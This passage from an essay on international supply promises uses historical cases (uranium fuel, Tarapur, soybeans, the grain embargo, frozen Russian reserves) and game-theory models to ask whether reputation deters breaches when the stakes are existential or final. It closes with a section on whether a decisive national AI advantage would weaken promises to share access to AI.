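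*Revisiting Reputation* also tested the question with data on militarised disputes between 1816 and 2001. A country that had yielded in a dispute the year before was more than twice as likely to face a new challenge as one that had not yielded for ten years. The increase was still about 60% when challenges from the country it had yielded to were excluded, so other countries also drew a lesson. Yielding over territory made a new challenge over territory more than fifteen times as likely. Yielding over other matters had a far smaller effect on territorial challenges, and possibly none. This roughly fits what Downs and Jones would predict, although some countries may both yield and attract challenges because they are weak in ways the data do not capture. Replacing the leader who had yielded made no measurable difference, which suggests that foreigners attach the record to the state rather than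 to the leader.

Alliances resemble supply promises more closely, because one state promises to make sacrifices to help another. *Reliability, Reputation, and Alliance Formation* finds that states with a record of keeping their agreements were more likely to join later alliances. According to *How International Reputation Matters*, states that broke an alliance in "harder times", when many others were doing the same, found new allies more easily than states that broke one in easier times. Governments apparently excuse some broken alliances, much as lenders excuse some defaults.

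Unreliable states still find allies, however. In *International reputation and alliance portfolios*, Narang and LeVeck compare a government choosing allies to an investor who spreads money over several risky assets. They find that unreliable states are more likely to be in alliances with many members, where one failure does less harm, and that states with an unreliable partner form more alliances as insurance. Buyers of fuel, food and financial services have behaved similarly.

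### Reactor fuel from the United States

Most power reactors run on enriched uranium. Natural uranium contains about 0.7% of the isotope uranium-235, and enrichment plants raise that to 2 or 3%. In the early 1970s, only the United States enriched uranium for foreign customers on a large scale. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, reported in 1975 that the U.S. Atomic Energy Commission had a policy of assuring customers of fuel for the expected life of their reactors, on essentially the same terms for foreigners as for Americans.

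In June 1974 the US Atomic Energy Commission stopped signing long-term contracts because it was running out of capacity. "We closed the order book," an official later said in a Nuclear Regulatory Commission transcript. Running at their limit, the three US enrichment plants could fuel reactors with a combined output of about 320,000 megawatts, but signed contracts and pending requests came to 364,000.

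The Commission did not breach any existing contracts, but it departed from its rules for customers still waiting for one. It made an exception for Egypt, Israel and Iran because President Nixon had promised them fuel. American agreements gave foreign countries equitable access, which officials had always explained as first come, first served. On that basis Japan would have received 25 of the 27 contracts it wanted, and western European countries only one of their 33. The Commission instead gave five of Japan's 25 to France, Germany and Spain, and one to Puerto Rico.

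Another 45 foreign requesters got only conditional contracts, which would take effect if regulators approved the reuse of plutonium as fuel. Nixon assured them they would get their fuel regardless. But at the time of GAO's report, no private company had firmly committed to building the new plant this might require.

The main European plans to build enrichment plants predated the halt, though GAO thought the halt might have encouraged other countries to build their own. Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands had agreed in 1970 to enrich uranium together through Urenco, and France had set up a second group, Eurodif, by 1973. In March 1974, three months before the halt, the Commission's Brussels office reported that European utilities had little interest in American contracts, partly because they expected to buy from these two groups. The oil crisis and doubts about whether the new plants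 would open on time then led the utilities to seek American contracts again, just as the order book was closing.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of March 1978 set stricter conditions for American export licences, including for fuel that customers had already contracted to buy. To receive these exports, countries without recognised nuclear weapons would soon have to accept international inspection of all their nuclear facilities. India had tested a nuclear device in 1974, and Congress wanted to stop more countries from acquiring nuclear weapons. This was a serious security interest, but few Americans would have said that their country's survival depended on any one fuel shipment.

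In *Staff Meetings with Euratom and DOE Representatives*, Shea (1979) told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licensed the exports, that foreign customers had ended eight enrichment contracts by the following spring. One, worth about $75 million, was for a reactor at Philippsburg in West Germany. The utility's representatives came to Washington and explained that they were pleased with the quality, the price and the punctual deliveries, but worried about the export licence, which had to pass through several departments and agencies, any of which could hold up the fuel. They regarded political changes to licensing as equivalent to a breach of contract. They were prepared to pay more elsewhere, and had arranged to buy from Urenco and, despite the Cold War, from the Soviet Union as insurance against American export policy.

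The cancellations also had other motives. Officials from Euratom, the European Community's nuclear authority, said the main reason was to use spare capacity at European plants. The Philippsburg utility had enlarged its planned reactor and asked the Americans for more fuel, but they had none left to promise. By 1979 the market also had a surplus of enrichment, and the utility's contract let it leave without penalty if it gave about three and a half years' notice.

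The United States still had 129 foreign contracts, worth $13 billion in future sales, so the cancellations amounted to roughly 6% of the total. Customers left where they had another supplier. Europe could make much of the ordinary reactor fuel it needed, but it depended entirely on the United States for highly enriched uranium. Euratom complained about the licensing of that material as well and asked for quicker decisions, but it had no immediate plans to make its own.

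### India's reactors at Tarapur

India had given up more than the Germans had. On 8 August 1963, it signed an agreement with the United States for a nuclear power station at Tarapur, near Bombay, according to the IAEA's *INFCIRC/154*. General Electric built two reactors there, and the United States was to supply their enriched uranium for 30 years, according to Business India (1993). France had offered reactors without international inspection. India chose the American ones, which came with some inspection, because the US Export-Import Bank offered a favourable loan, according to the Wilson Center's *From the Peaceful Atom to the Peaceful Explosion*.

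After India's nuclear test in May 1974, the United States set up a group of supplier countries to restrict nuclear trade, and it halted its own nuclear exports to India a few years later, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Cooperation with India* (2011). The 1978 Act required India to open all its nuclear facilities to inspectors, and India refused. It had accepted inspections at Tarapur but had never agreed to them elsewhere, so it regarded the new condition as a breach. Many Americans thought the test had released the United States from any duty to supply fuel.

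The dispute peaked in 1980, when the U.S. Senate held hearings on two applications to export about 38 tons of fuel for Tarapur. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had refused the licences. President Carter overruled it, and in September the Senate voted 48 to 46 to let the shipment go ahead. One argument for shipping the fuel was that India might otherwise declare the 1963 agreement void and end the inspections at Tarapur, where spent fuel containing plutonium had been building up. India could therefore retaliate to some extent and did not depend on reputation alone.

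American fuel supplies to India ended, and in 1982 France agreed to take over, according to the Wisconsin Project's *India Nuclear Milestones*. French fuel arrived the following May. The United States had agreed to this arrangement, which ended its fuel sales but preserved the inspections it cared about most. India kept its reactors running but had trouble getting American spare parts.

American law prevented India from buying American reactors in the decades that followed, so the absence of sales is weak evidence about India's trust in the United States. In 2005 President Bush announced that he would seek full civil nuclear cooperation with India. An agreement that took effect in 2008 committed the United States to support an Indian fuel reserve large enough to cover interruptions over the lifetime of India's reactors. India was willing to deal with the same supplier again, but a quarter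 of a century after losing its fuel, it wanted protection against another cutoff.

### Soybeans for Japan

In the summer of 1973 the United States restricted soybean exports to hold down food prices at home. The Peruvian anchovy catch had collapsed, which left the world short of fish meal for animal feed, and farmers bought soybeans instead. Soybean prices roughly tripled in a year. On 27 June the Nixon administration stopped exports. Five days later it replaced the ban with licences that let exporters fill half of their outstanding orders for soybeans and 40% of those for soybean meal. The restrictions had ended by early October.

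The American government overrode contracts between foreign buyers and private exporters, but it had not guaranteed these supplies itself. Japan bought about 90 percent of its soybeans from the United States and used soybeans to make tofu, soy sauce, cooking oil and animal feed. The American government had consumer prices and inflation at stake, which is much less serious than a security threat.

Japan responded by seeking another source and a firmer promise from the United States. In 1974 Prime Minister Tanaka visited Brazil, where the two governments agreed to cooperate in farming the Cerrado, a vast savanna barely used for crops. In 1975 the United States informally agreed to supply Japan with about 14 million tonnes of grain and soybeans a year for three years. Japan was protecting itself, in Downs and Jones's sense, and did not retaliate by restricting other imports from the United States.

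The American export ban and the high prices of 1973 probably encouraged Brazilian farmers to grow soybeans, but it is hard to say how much of Brazil's later growth as a rival producer would have happened without them. Brazil's harvest grew from about 1.5 million tonnes in 1970 to about 15 million in 1980. It had already more than doubled by 1972, before the ban, with help from Brazilian farm policy. Most of the growth in the 1970s took place in the south of the country, and the joint programme in the Cerrado started only in 1979.

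Japan continued to buy most of its soybeans from the United States for decades. American farmers lost more when Brazil began to compete for buyers elsewhere, including many that the ban had never affected. A supplier that breaks a promise can therefore lose business to a new competitor even if its old customers stay.

### Grain for the Soviet Union

The grain embargo of 1980 is unusual because the United States kept delivering the grain it had guaranteed and cancelled the rest. In October 1975, the Soviet Union agreed to buy at least 6 million tonnes of American wheat and maize a year for five years. It could buy another 2 million tonnes a year without consulting the United States, but larger purchases required consultation. The United States promised not to restrict the first 8 million tonnes unless its own grain supply fell below a stated level, so the agreement in effect defined an excusable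 interruption in advance.

The United States had offered to sell the Soviet Union up to 25 million tonnes of grain in the year from October 1979. On 4 January 1980, after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, President Carter cancelled the 17 million tonnes above the guaranteed amount. American exporters still delivered the guaranteed 8 million tonnes. Carter wanted to punish the invasion, which he described as a grave threat to peace, and to discourage further advances. But American survival did not depend on denying the Soviet Union grain for its cattle.

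The Soviet Union replaced much of the lost grain. Argentina refused to join the embargo, sold to Moscow at higher prices, and in July 1980 agreed to supply at least 4.5 million tonnes of maize, sorghum and soybeans a year. Canada signed a long-term agreement in 1981. President Reagan ended the embargo in April of that year. American exporters had supplied about three quarters of Soviet grain imports in the year before the invasion, but supplied roughly a third or less in each of the two years after the embargo ended.

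The Soviet government was also an adversary and may have wanted to depend less on American grain whether or not it trusted the United States to deliver. In the early 1980s, a strong dollar and American price supports made the grain expensive. Downs and Jones would expect other customers to learn little from the embargo, because those customers had not invaded another country.

American politicians nevertheless acted as if they had a reputation to repair. A law passed at the end of 1982 protected farm exports already under contract for delivery within 270 days of any new embargo, except in war or a declared national emergency. A new agreement in 1983 raised the Soviet Union's minimum yearly purchase to 9 million tonnes. The Soviet Union had kept buying guaranteed grain during the embargo and signed another guarantee afterwards, so it seems to have distinguished between what the United States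 had promised and what it had merely offered.

### Russia's central-bank reserves

Central banks hold dollars, euros and other foreign currencies to pay for imports and support their own currency in an emergency. They hold them because they expect to be able to spend them, although the issuing countries have not promised in a treaty that they always will be. Many countries' laws also protect central-bank property from seizure by private creditors. This arrangement resembles a promise to supply a service, which here is the use of one's own money.

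On 26 February 2022, two days after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the United States, the European Commission, Britain, Canada and several other governments announced that they would prevent Russia's central bank from using its reserves. The measures took effect within days and immobilised about $300 billion, nearly half of Russia's reserves, most of it in the European Union. Russia remained the legal owner but couldn't spend the money, and in 2024 the EU began giving Ukraine most of the extra profits that European depositories earned on it. The stakes were high for these governments because they faced a major war in Europe, and some of Russia's neighbours thought their own survival might depend on how it ended.

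Reserve managers in other countries did not abandon the dollar after the freeze. According to the International Monetary Fund, the dollar's share of the world's reported currency reserves was about 59% at the end of 2021 and about 58% three years later. The share had been about 71% in 2000, so it fell more slowly after the freeze than it had on average in the two decades before. It fell again in the first half of 2025, almost entirely because the dollar weakened against other currencies.

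The currency figures leave out gold, which a central bank can keep in its own vaults, beyond the reach of foreign governments. The World Gold Council, an industry body, estimates that central banks bought more than 1,000 tonnes in each year from 2022 to 2024, about twice the yearly average of the previous decade. China was among the buyers, and its reported holdings of US government bonds fell from about $1 trillion at the start of 2022 to about $760 billion at the end of 2024. Lower bond prices account for part of that fall, and China may have moved some bonds to accounts in other countries.

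This fits Downs and Jones's view that a breach worries those who could face the same treatment. China can imagine a conflict in which western governments would freeze its reserves, while Japan has little reason to. But Poland's central bank bought more gold in 2024 than any other, and as a member of the EU and NATO, Poland is very unlikely to have feared that its allies would freeze its dollars. Inflation, government debt and the war in Ukraine gave it reasons to buy gold that were unrelated to distrust of reserve currencies.

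Recipients also had few alternatives. The governments that issue the euro, the pound and the yen took part in the freeze, and Switzerland adopted the EU's measures. A central bank that distrusted the United States after 2022 therefore couldn't escape the risk by changing its dollars into euros. China's currency made up only about 2% of reported reserves, and Chinese rules limit how freely foreigners can move money in and out of the country.

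### Slow losses and untested promises

Recipients looked for other sources in all four cases, and most kept dealing with the supplier meanwhile, as most of Venture Global's gas customers did. They responded in much the same way whether the reason was security, a lack of capacity or high food prices. A buyer that needs fuel next winter must prepare for a failed delivery whatever the supplier's motive. The reason had more effect on which onlookers had cause to worry.

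The supplier's loss depended on what alternatives recipients had and how soon they could use them. The Soviet Union could buy Argentine grain within months, whereas a new enrichment plant or farming region takes years. Delay reduces the loss. In the earlier example, a supplier that earns 10 a year from honest dealing and has a discount factor of 0.9 loses 90 if its customer leaves the following year. If the customer needs six more years to build an alternative, the loss falls to about 48 in today's terms, or about 24 if the customer then moves only half of its business.

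These cases cannot show how often reputation prevents a cut-off, because the supplier restricted something in each of them. Counting kept promises would not show this either, because many are as easy to keep as the one in Guzman's example, a pact in which Iceland and Lesotho promise not to invade each other. An unreliable state may also have broken few promises because other states, like the coffee buyers, avoided relying on it. Gibler (2008) says in *The Costs of Reneging* that such strategic selection has hampered statistical tests of reputation.

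The most useful evidence would be cases where officials seriously considered a cut-off and decided against it, but these rarely become public. Two did in 1980, when Carter allowed the guaranteed grain shipments to continue and the Senate allowed the fuel shipment to Tarapur. Concern for America's reputation may have influenced both decisions. But stopping the last 8 million tonnes of grain would also have angered American farmers, who had already lost much of the Soviet market, and withholding the uranium might have ended the inspections at Tarapur.

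## Why does an existential or final stake weaken reputation?

When the United States stopped exporting soybeans in 1973, and fuel for Tarapur a few years later, it could expect to survive whatever it did and to go on dealing with the countries it had let down. An existential stake, by contrast, makes a supplier fear for its survival, which raises the gain from breaking a promise. A final stake lets the supplier escape punishment, which lowers the expected loss.

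The argument that reputation fails at such moments has four premises:

1. When survival is at stake, a breach gains the supplier more than any loss of trade could cost it.
2. When the stake is final, nobody can punish the supplier afterwards.
3. The supplier and the recipients both see this coming.
4. Because they see it coming, they stop cooperating well before the crisis.

Either of the first two premises would be enough to predict that a supply promise will be broken during the crisis. The other two predict harm in the quiet years before the crisis as well.

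### A danger to survival

The supplier in the earlier examples earns 10 a year from honest dealing and would lose 90 by breaking its promise. Suppose that a breach would gain it 30 in the ordinary way, for example by freeing scarce fuel for its own power stations. It also believes that continued delivery would create a risk r of its own destruction, perhaps because the recipient might use the fuel for weapons. It values its survival at 1,000, which covers everything it expects to enjoy later, including its dealings with recipients. Its gain from breach is then

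G = 30 + 1,000·r

This exceeds 90 once r is above 6%. If the supplier valued its survival at 10,000, a risk above 0.6% would be enough. More trade helps somewhat. If honest dealing were worth 20 a year, the limit would be 180 and the supplier would tolerate a risk of up to 15%.

The premise is too strong if it means that survival outweighs everything else. A government that put infinite value on survival would break every promise that carried the slightest danger, but governments regularly accept small dangers, for instance when they cut defence budgets to pay for pensions. An existential stake should therefore outweigh a supplier's concern for its reputation only if the supplier thinks the danger is substantial.

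Breaking a promise may also be dangerous in itself. If a supplier that cut off an ally would lose military bases and friends, and this created a 4% risk of destruction, the supplier would keep its promise until the risk from delivery passed 10%. This is probably the best objection where the recipients are allies, since they contribute to the supplier's security as well as its income.

### Beyond punishment

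With a purely final stake, the supplier is in no danger and the gain from breach stays at 30. But there is a probability p that the breach will leave it beyond punishment, so its expected loss is only

(1 − p)·90

The expected loss falls below 30 once p passes two thirds. At p = 90% it is 9, so the supplier would break its promise for less than it earns from one year of honest dealing. Doubling the value of the trade would raise that threshold from 67% to 83%, but no amount of trade will deter a supplier that is certain to escape punishment.

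The two kinds of stake can also combine. If p is one third, the expected loss is 60, so a 3% risk to survival is enough to make a breach worthwhile.

Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* describes an extreme case. Two gunslingers would each rather live in peace than fight a duel, but each would most like to shoot the other in the back. Neither can deter the other by threatening to stop cooperating after a betrayal, because a dead gunslinger cannot carry out the threat. This is true however long the two might otherwise have lived side by side.

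A supplier that cuts off one recipient is rarely in that position, because other states can still react. Even a dominant supplier may want things that only willing partners provide. If such things made up half of the 90, the expected loss could not fall below 45, so it would always exceed the gain from a breach worth 30. The premise holds only if the supplier no longer needs its partners' cooperation or can force it.

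### Counting back from the last year

If everyone knows that in ten years the supplier will no longer need its customers, they expect it to break its promise in year ten. That expectation removes the supplier's reason to deliver in year nine, and so on back to year one, as with Cole and Kehoe's space station. Economists call this unravelling. Both sides lose nine years of dealings that would have benefited them.

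Unravelling requires a known last year. If the relationship instead has a 10% chance of ending each year, the limit on the gain from breach falls from 90 to about 43, but not to zero. The last year must also be common knowledge, meaning that both sides know it, both know that the other knows it, and so on without end. *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma When the Number of Stages Is Not Commonly Known* shows that even a very small departure from common knowledge of the number of rounds makes cooperation possible. Governments seldom have such certainty about when one of them will become dominant.

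The slight doubt about a player's character that MacLeod discusses can prevent unravelling even if everyone knows which round is last. Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982), in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, calculated how much cooperation such doubt guarantees. In their game, two players who cooperate get 1 each per round, and two who defect get nothing. Suppose a player who defects against a cooperator gets 1.5 and the victim loses 1. Suppose also that one player thinks there is a 10% chance that the other always plays tit-for-tat, cooperating at first and then copying the opponent's previous move.

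With 100 rounds left, a player who cooperates until the other defects can expect a payoff of at least 0.1 × 100 − 1, or 9. Constant defection would give both players nothing, so cooperation is worth trying. A selfish opponent who understands this has reason to imitate a tit-for-tat player.

Kreps and his co-authors proved that the number of rounds with any defection has a ceiling, which depends on the size of the doubt but not on the length of the game. If one sets aside equilibria that the players could improve on, nobody defects while more than

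1 + (2a − 4b + 2δ) / δ

rounds remain. Here a is the payoff from defecting against a cooperator, b is the victim's payoff and δ is the chance of meeting a tit-for-tat player. With a = 1.5, b = −1 and δ = 10%, this comes to 73 rounds. In a game of 1,000 rounds, the players would therefore cooperate for at least the first 927. With δ = 1%, the figure is 703.

These ceilings are far from exact. Kreps and colleagues point out that the formula gives a ceiling of 10 rounds even if the other player is certain to play tit-for-tat, although a selfish player would then defect only in the last round. Still, a guarantee that excludes the last 73 rounds would cover none of the deliveries to a state that receives fuel once a year under a ten-year contract.

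The same idea gives a more useful result if only the supplier can cheat. Suppose recipients rely on a supplier only if it is at least 75% likely to deliver, as in the earlier example based on Pei's model. In the last year only an upright supplier delivers, so recipients must be 75% sure that the supplier is upright. With two years left, they need only be 56% sure (0.75²), because a selfish supplier will sometimes deliver in order to be trusted for one more year. With ten years left, 0.75¹⁰, or about 6%, is enough. (With a discount factor of 0.9, this works as long as the gain from breach is no more than 90.)

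A little doubt about whether the supplier is selfish can therefore protect the early years of a promise, but it protects the later years much less. If recipients think there is a 20% chance that the supplier is upright, a selfish supplier will certainly deliver in the first four of the ten years. It may breach in any of the next five, and if it has not breached by then, it certainly will in the tenth, so recipients who wanted lasting access would still lose it.

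Cooperation can survive even when neither player is really deceived. Kreps and his co-authors describe a player who knows that his opponent is selfish, while the opponent is not sure whether he knows. The opponent pretends to be a tit-for-tat player, and the first player pretends to believe it, because both profit from the pretence.

However, if the only doubt is whether one player enjoys cooperating, and everyone knows that the other gains by defecting, both players defect throughout. This may matter when recipients can also cheat, for example by taking the fuel and ignoring the rules attached to it.

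### What players do when they know the end

In *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Andreoni and Miller tested the theory of Kreps and his co-authors in the laboratory and concluded that it predicts behaviour well. In *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2017) reanalysed that experiment and four others, with 340 players in all, and then ran a larger one of their own.

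In the new experiment, students played 20 or 30 games with changing partners and always knew how many rounds a game would last. Two players who cooperated got 51 points each, and two who defected got 39 each. When the temptation to defect was weak, a player who defected against a cooperator got 63 points and the cooperator got 22. When it was strong, they got 87 and 5.

The table shows how often players cooperated from the sixteenth game onwards. The "confidence needed" is how sure a player must be that the partner will cooperate until someone defects, before doing the same is a better choice than defecting from the start.

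| Version | Confidence needed | Cooperated in first round | Cooperated in last round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak temptation, 8 rounds | 19% | 88.2% | 3.0% |
| Strong temptation, 8 rounds | 41% | 57.1% | 4.0% |
| Weak temptation, 4 rounds | 41% | 45.2% | 3.8% |
| Strong temptation, 4 rounds | 100% | 19.5% | 3.2% |

In every version, cooperation had almost disappeared by the last round. First-round cooperation depended on how much the players could gain from cooperating compared with what they risked. It did not differ by a statistically significant amount between the two versions that required 41% confidence, although one lasted twice as long. This counts against the common idea that people cooperate in longer games mainly because they can't think that many steps ahead.

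Cooperation did unravel somewhat with experience. In the eight-round version with a weak temptation, among pairs that got past the first round, the most common breakdown point came about one round earlier for every ten games played. Over the same period, first-round cooperation rose from about 80% in the first fifteen games to 88% in the rest. Embrey and colleagues also simulated much longer play, using their estimates of how each student learned. In the same eight-round version, some early-round cooperation survived even after 1,000 games, while in the other three versions it soon fell below 10%.

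Longer experiments suggest that unravelling can stop. Mao, Suri and colleagues (2017) had 94 people play up to 400 ten-round games over twenty weekdays. The first defection came earlier and earlier for several days, but its timing settled after about a week. About 40% of the players avoided unravelling, and the researchers call them resilient cooperators. Nachbar (1989), in *The evolution of cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma*, found in computer simulations that cooperation could flourish for long periods before dying out.

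Removing the known end would not fully solve the problem either. According to *Facing the Grim Truth*, many people always defect even in games with no fixed end, where they could have sustained cooperation.

The experiments are good evidence that people who foresee the end of a relationship can still cooperate for most of it, but weaker evidence about how states would act when facing a final stake. In the new experiment, the students earned about $12 to $35, nobody risked ruin, and the temptation in the last round was no larger than in the first. A supplier about to become dominant might gain more from one breach than from decades of ordinary dealing, and its recipients might lose as much.

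### Promises that a shift of power undoes

An agreement can also collapse because one side foresees a breach, even when both sides know each other's motives perfectly. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) explains some wars this way. A state that is growing stronger promises not to use its future strength against a rival, but the rival knows that the promise won't be worth keeping later, so it fights while it still can.

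Suppose two states share benefits of 10 a year, worth 100 in all with a discount factor of 0.9. If they fight, the winner takes everything, and each side loses 10 from the fighting. The rising state has a 40% chance of winning this year and a 70% chance from next year on. The declining state therefore expects 60 − 10 = 50 from fighting now.

To buy peace, the rising state could give up the whole 10 this year. But from next year it could get 70 − 10 = 60 by fighting, so the declining state will not believe a promise to accept less. That leaves 40 for the declining state, worth 36 today. The best believable offer is 10 + 36 = 46, so the declining state prefers to fight for 50. War wastes 20, and both would have been better off with a permanent division of 40 for the rising state and 60 for the declining state, but the rising state cannot commit to it.

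If the rising state's chance of winning had grown only to 60%, it could have offered up to 55 and kept the peace. The result therefore depends on how fast power shifts. In Powell's general condition, agreements fail when the shift of power from one period to the next exceeds the surplus from avoiding a fight. In the example, the shift is 0.9 × 60 − 30 = 24 and the surplus is 20. If the rise from 40% to 70% took two equal yearly steps, neither would be large enough to cause a war.

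Recipients of a supply promise seldom go to war over it, but they face a similar choice. They can accept the promise and give up their own production, or pay more to keep producing while they still have the plants and engineers. If accepting would make the supplier much stronger, recipients may sensibly refuse even if they trust its present intentions. Fearon stresses that the distrust comes from the situation and would arise even if neither side were greedy or uncertain about the other.

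He cites Finland as an example. In 1939 the Soviet Union wanted some tiny Finnish islands that Stalin seems to have thought he needed to defend Leningrad. Finland refused largely because it expected him to use the islands to press for more, and the dispute ended in a war that both sides wanted to avoid. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies the same reasoning to a race for superintelligence.

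Expecting a breach may also make each side want to move first. Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007), following Powell, note that a first-strike advantage has the same effect as a large, rapid shift of power, because a state that holds back lets the advantage pass to its opponent. Similarly, a recipient that expects a cut-off might start ignoring the supplier's rules before deliveries stop.

The strongest objection to this theory is that such shifts may seldom occur. Monteiro and Debs (2018), in *An Economic Theory of War*, call large and rapid shifts of economic power exceedingly rare. Few long-term suppliers will outgrow their customers within a year or two, and over a longer period the two sides can revise their terms. A rising state may also have reason to limit its own new strength. Fearon gives the example of European powers that gained territory and let their rivals gain some in compensation,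 which gave the rivals less reason to attack. A supplier could likewise leave recipients with enough capacity of their own to make its promise believable.

### Fear of ruin and hope of dominance

A supplier that breaks its promise out of fear wants to keep what it has, and it accepts that its partners will punish it. A supplier that hopes for dominance expects to gain something new and to escape punishment, so its hope both increases the temptation to break the promise and weakens the deterrent.

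Suppose a breach gives the supplier a chance q of dominance, which would be worth an extra 200 and let it escape punishment. Its expected gain is then 30 + 200·q, and its expected loss is (1 − q)·90. Breaching is worthwhile once q exceeds about 21%. If dominance only let the supplier escape punishment, q would have to exceed about 67%.

The motives also call for different responses. If a supplier is afraid of how a recipient will use its fuel, the recipient can admit inspectors or give up the equipment that caused the alarm. Once the danger has passed, the supplier has reason to resume deliveries, and its other customers have some reason to excuse the interruption. None of this works with a supplier that wants dominance. A recipient that makes itself more harmless may even make it safer for such a supplier to break its promise.

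The motives can be hard to tell apart, because a government may seek dominance out of fear of what a rival would do with it. That fear doesn't have to be of invasion. Fearon argues that a declining state typically fights because it fears the peace terms it would later have to accept. In his reading, the United States went to war over Kuwait in 1991 to stop Iraq from controlling so much oil that it could pressure countries that relied on it. The American government did not fear an Iraqi invasion of the United States. States can therefore go to war to avoid future dependence on a powerful supplier, even when their survival is not in question.

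### When the supplier misjudges the stake

A supplier acts on the danger it perceives, which may differ from the real one. Suppose continued delivery carries a true risk of 2%. The supplier's gain from breaking its promise is then 50, and it should keep the promise. If frightened officials estimate the risk at 8%, the gain appears to be 110 and they break the promise.

The supplier can also overestimate its chance of escaping punishment. If punishment would lose it 90 and it puts its chance of escape at 80%, it expects to lose 18 and will breach for a gain of 30. If the true chance is 30%, the expected loss is 63 and the breach is a mistake. Its partners may then punish it severely, but the recipient has already lost its supply.

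Governments sometimes misjudge their chances in a war or the advantage of striking first. Before the war of 1904, according to Fearon, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could defeat Japan and that Japan would not dare to attack. The Japanese chief of staff put his country's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. Russia made no real concessions and lost the war. In July 1914 European leaders apparently held extreme views about the advantage of striking first, although they had lived at peace with the same military technology until then. A supplier's belief that it must act now or never can likewise change within weeks, even if the balance of power does not.

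Recipients therefore have to estimate what the supplier believes, and they can't trust its own account. A supplier has reason to exaggerate the danger it faces if it wants them to excuse a breach. If it wants them to keep relying on it, it has reason to hide both its fears and any hope that it will soon be beyond punishment.

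## Would a decisive AI advantage put access promises beyond the reach of reputation?

If AI gave one state a decisive strategic advantage over all its rivals, its government might expect that nobody could punish it for breaking a promise to give others access to its AI systems. Researchers disagree about whether AI could provide such an advantage, mainly because some rivals have nuclear weapons.

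### What a decisive advantage would require

Patell and Guest (2026) suggest in *Demonstrating Restraint* that if the United States alone had AI that outperformed people at most or all mental work, it might be able to design new kinds of weapons, carry out devastating cyberattacks and run very skilful influence campaigns abroad. A small lead might also grow into a large one, because better AI systems help to build the next ones. According to Patell and Guest, *Situational Awareness* (2024), by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, and *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, claim that such a lead might upset nuclear deterrence and so become decisive.

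Nuclear deterrence works as long as the victim of an attack can strike back. To prevent retaliation, an attacker would have to destroy almost all of the victim's missile silos, mobile launchers and nuclear-armed submarines, as pimpale explains in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*. A state would have a decisive advantage if it could disable every other country's nuclear arsenal at once without suffering unacceptable damage in return. AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* argues that a disarming strike could become realistic by the mid-2030s. AI might cut the cost of developing and making military hardware to a tenth, so the leading state could quickly build what it needed, while states with weaker AI would struggle to build countermeasures in time.

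Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, who wrote about the subject for *Foreign Affairs*, are sceptical. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Winter-Levy called nuclear deterrence a key check on what even technologically powerful states can impose on weaker ones. A government can't rehearse a first strike on the real target, so it can hardly be confident that one would work. Rodriguez, the interviewer, added that a cyberattack may be the most plausible way to stop retaliation. Some command bunkers lie 700 metres underground, but the networks that connect leaders to their weapons are easier to reach. Some states, however, have systems designed to retaliate even if those networks fail.

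According to *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won’t end nuclear deterrence*, a summary of the interview, Russia or China could still do vast damage to the United States with 5% of its arsenal. That would be 30 warheads out of 600. An attacker would also need several operations to succeed together. If it had a 95% chance of disabling each of four groups of targets (silos, mobile launchers, submarines and command networks), and these chances were independent, it would disable all four only 81% of the time.

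Patell and Guest cite two further sceptical works, a forthcoming paper by Coates and a 2025 RAND paper by Mitre and co-authors. A decisive advantage would require the expected harm from retaliation to fall below a disastrous level and several demanding technical conditions to hold at once. Coates concludes that a state probably wouldn't gain such an advantage just by being the only one with powerful AI. The sceptics seem to have the stronger case for now, because the opposing case depends on forecasts about weapons that nobody has built, and a government that acted on those forecasts would risk its own cities.

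But this argument is much more reassuring for Russia and China than for the recipients of an access promise. Most recipients would have no nuclear weapons, and even a nuclear power would not use them over the loss of an AI service in its hospitals. A supplier could cut off Portugal or Kenya without fear of punishment if it wanted nothing more from them and expected no other country to react. It might therefore be able to break its promise safely with a lead well short of a decisive advantage. Nuclear deterrence helps recipients only indirectly. The United States has reason to keep its allies as long as Russia and China can threaten it, and some recipients will be among those allies.

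### Why an ambitious state would pretend to be restrained

Patell and Guest study a different promise, that the United States will not "trample" other countries, meaning use AI to threaten their survival. If rivals believed this promise, they would have less reason to start a war to stop the United States from gaining a decisive AI advantage. The promise could be useful even if such an advantage is impossible, because rivals may fear it anyway.

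The promise is hard to believe partly because the United States would make it now but would have to keep it after AI had made the country far stronger. Patell and Guest call this the power shift problem. Penalties may no longer deter the United States by then, because a sum that would hurt it today could be trivial if AI made it many times richer.

The type shift problem is that a government's aims may have changed by the time it gains a decisive AI advantage, either because new leaders have taken over or because dominance has come within reach. No official has ever held that much power, so a record of restraint in ordinary times may not convince rivals, who may assume the worst.

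A state might try to prove its good intentions by immediately paying for something such as research on making AI systems refuse to help with attacks on other countries. Patell and Guest use a formal model to show why this fails. Suppose each side would lose 20 from a war now, and dominance would be worth 100 to an aggressive state but nothing extra to a restrained one. If paying would prevent the war, the restrained state would pay up to 20. The aggressive state would pay up to 120, because it would avoid the war and keep its chance of dominance. Any payment large enough to deter the aggressive state would also deter the restrained one, so rivals can't tell from a payment which kind of state made it. Spreading the payments over later years makes no difference, because the state has to make them whether or not it keeps its promise.

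A penalty that the state suffers only if it breaks its promise can work. In the example, if the state would lose at least 100 in reputation by trampling, even an aggressive state would have no reason to do it. Rivals still could not tell which type of state they faced, but they would no longer need to know. Patell and Guest find only one case in which such a penalty would also reveal the type, which is when an aggressive state is so afraid of leaving its advantage unused that it would rather fight at once than accept the penalty.

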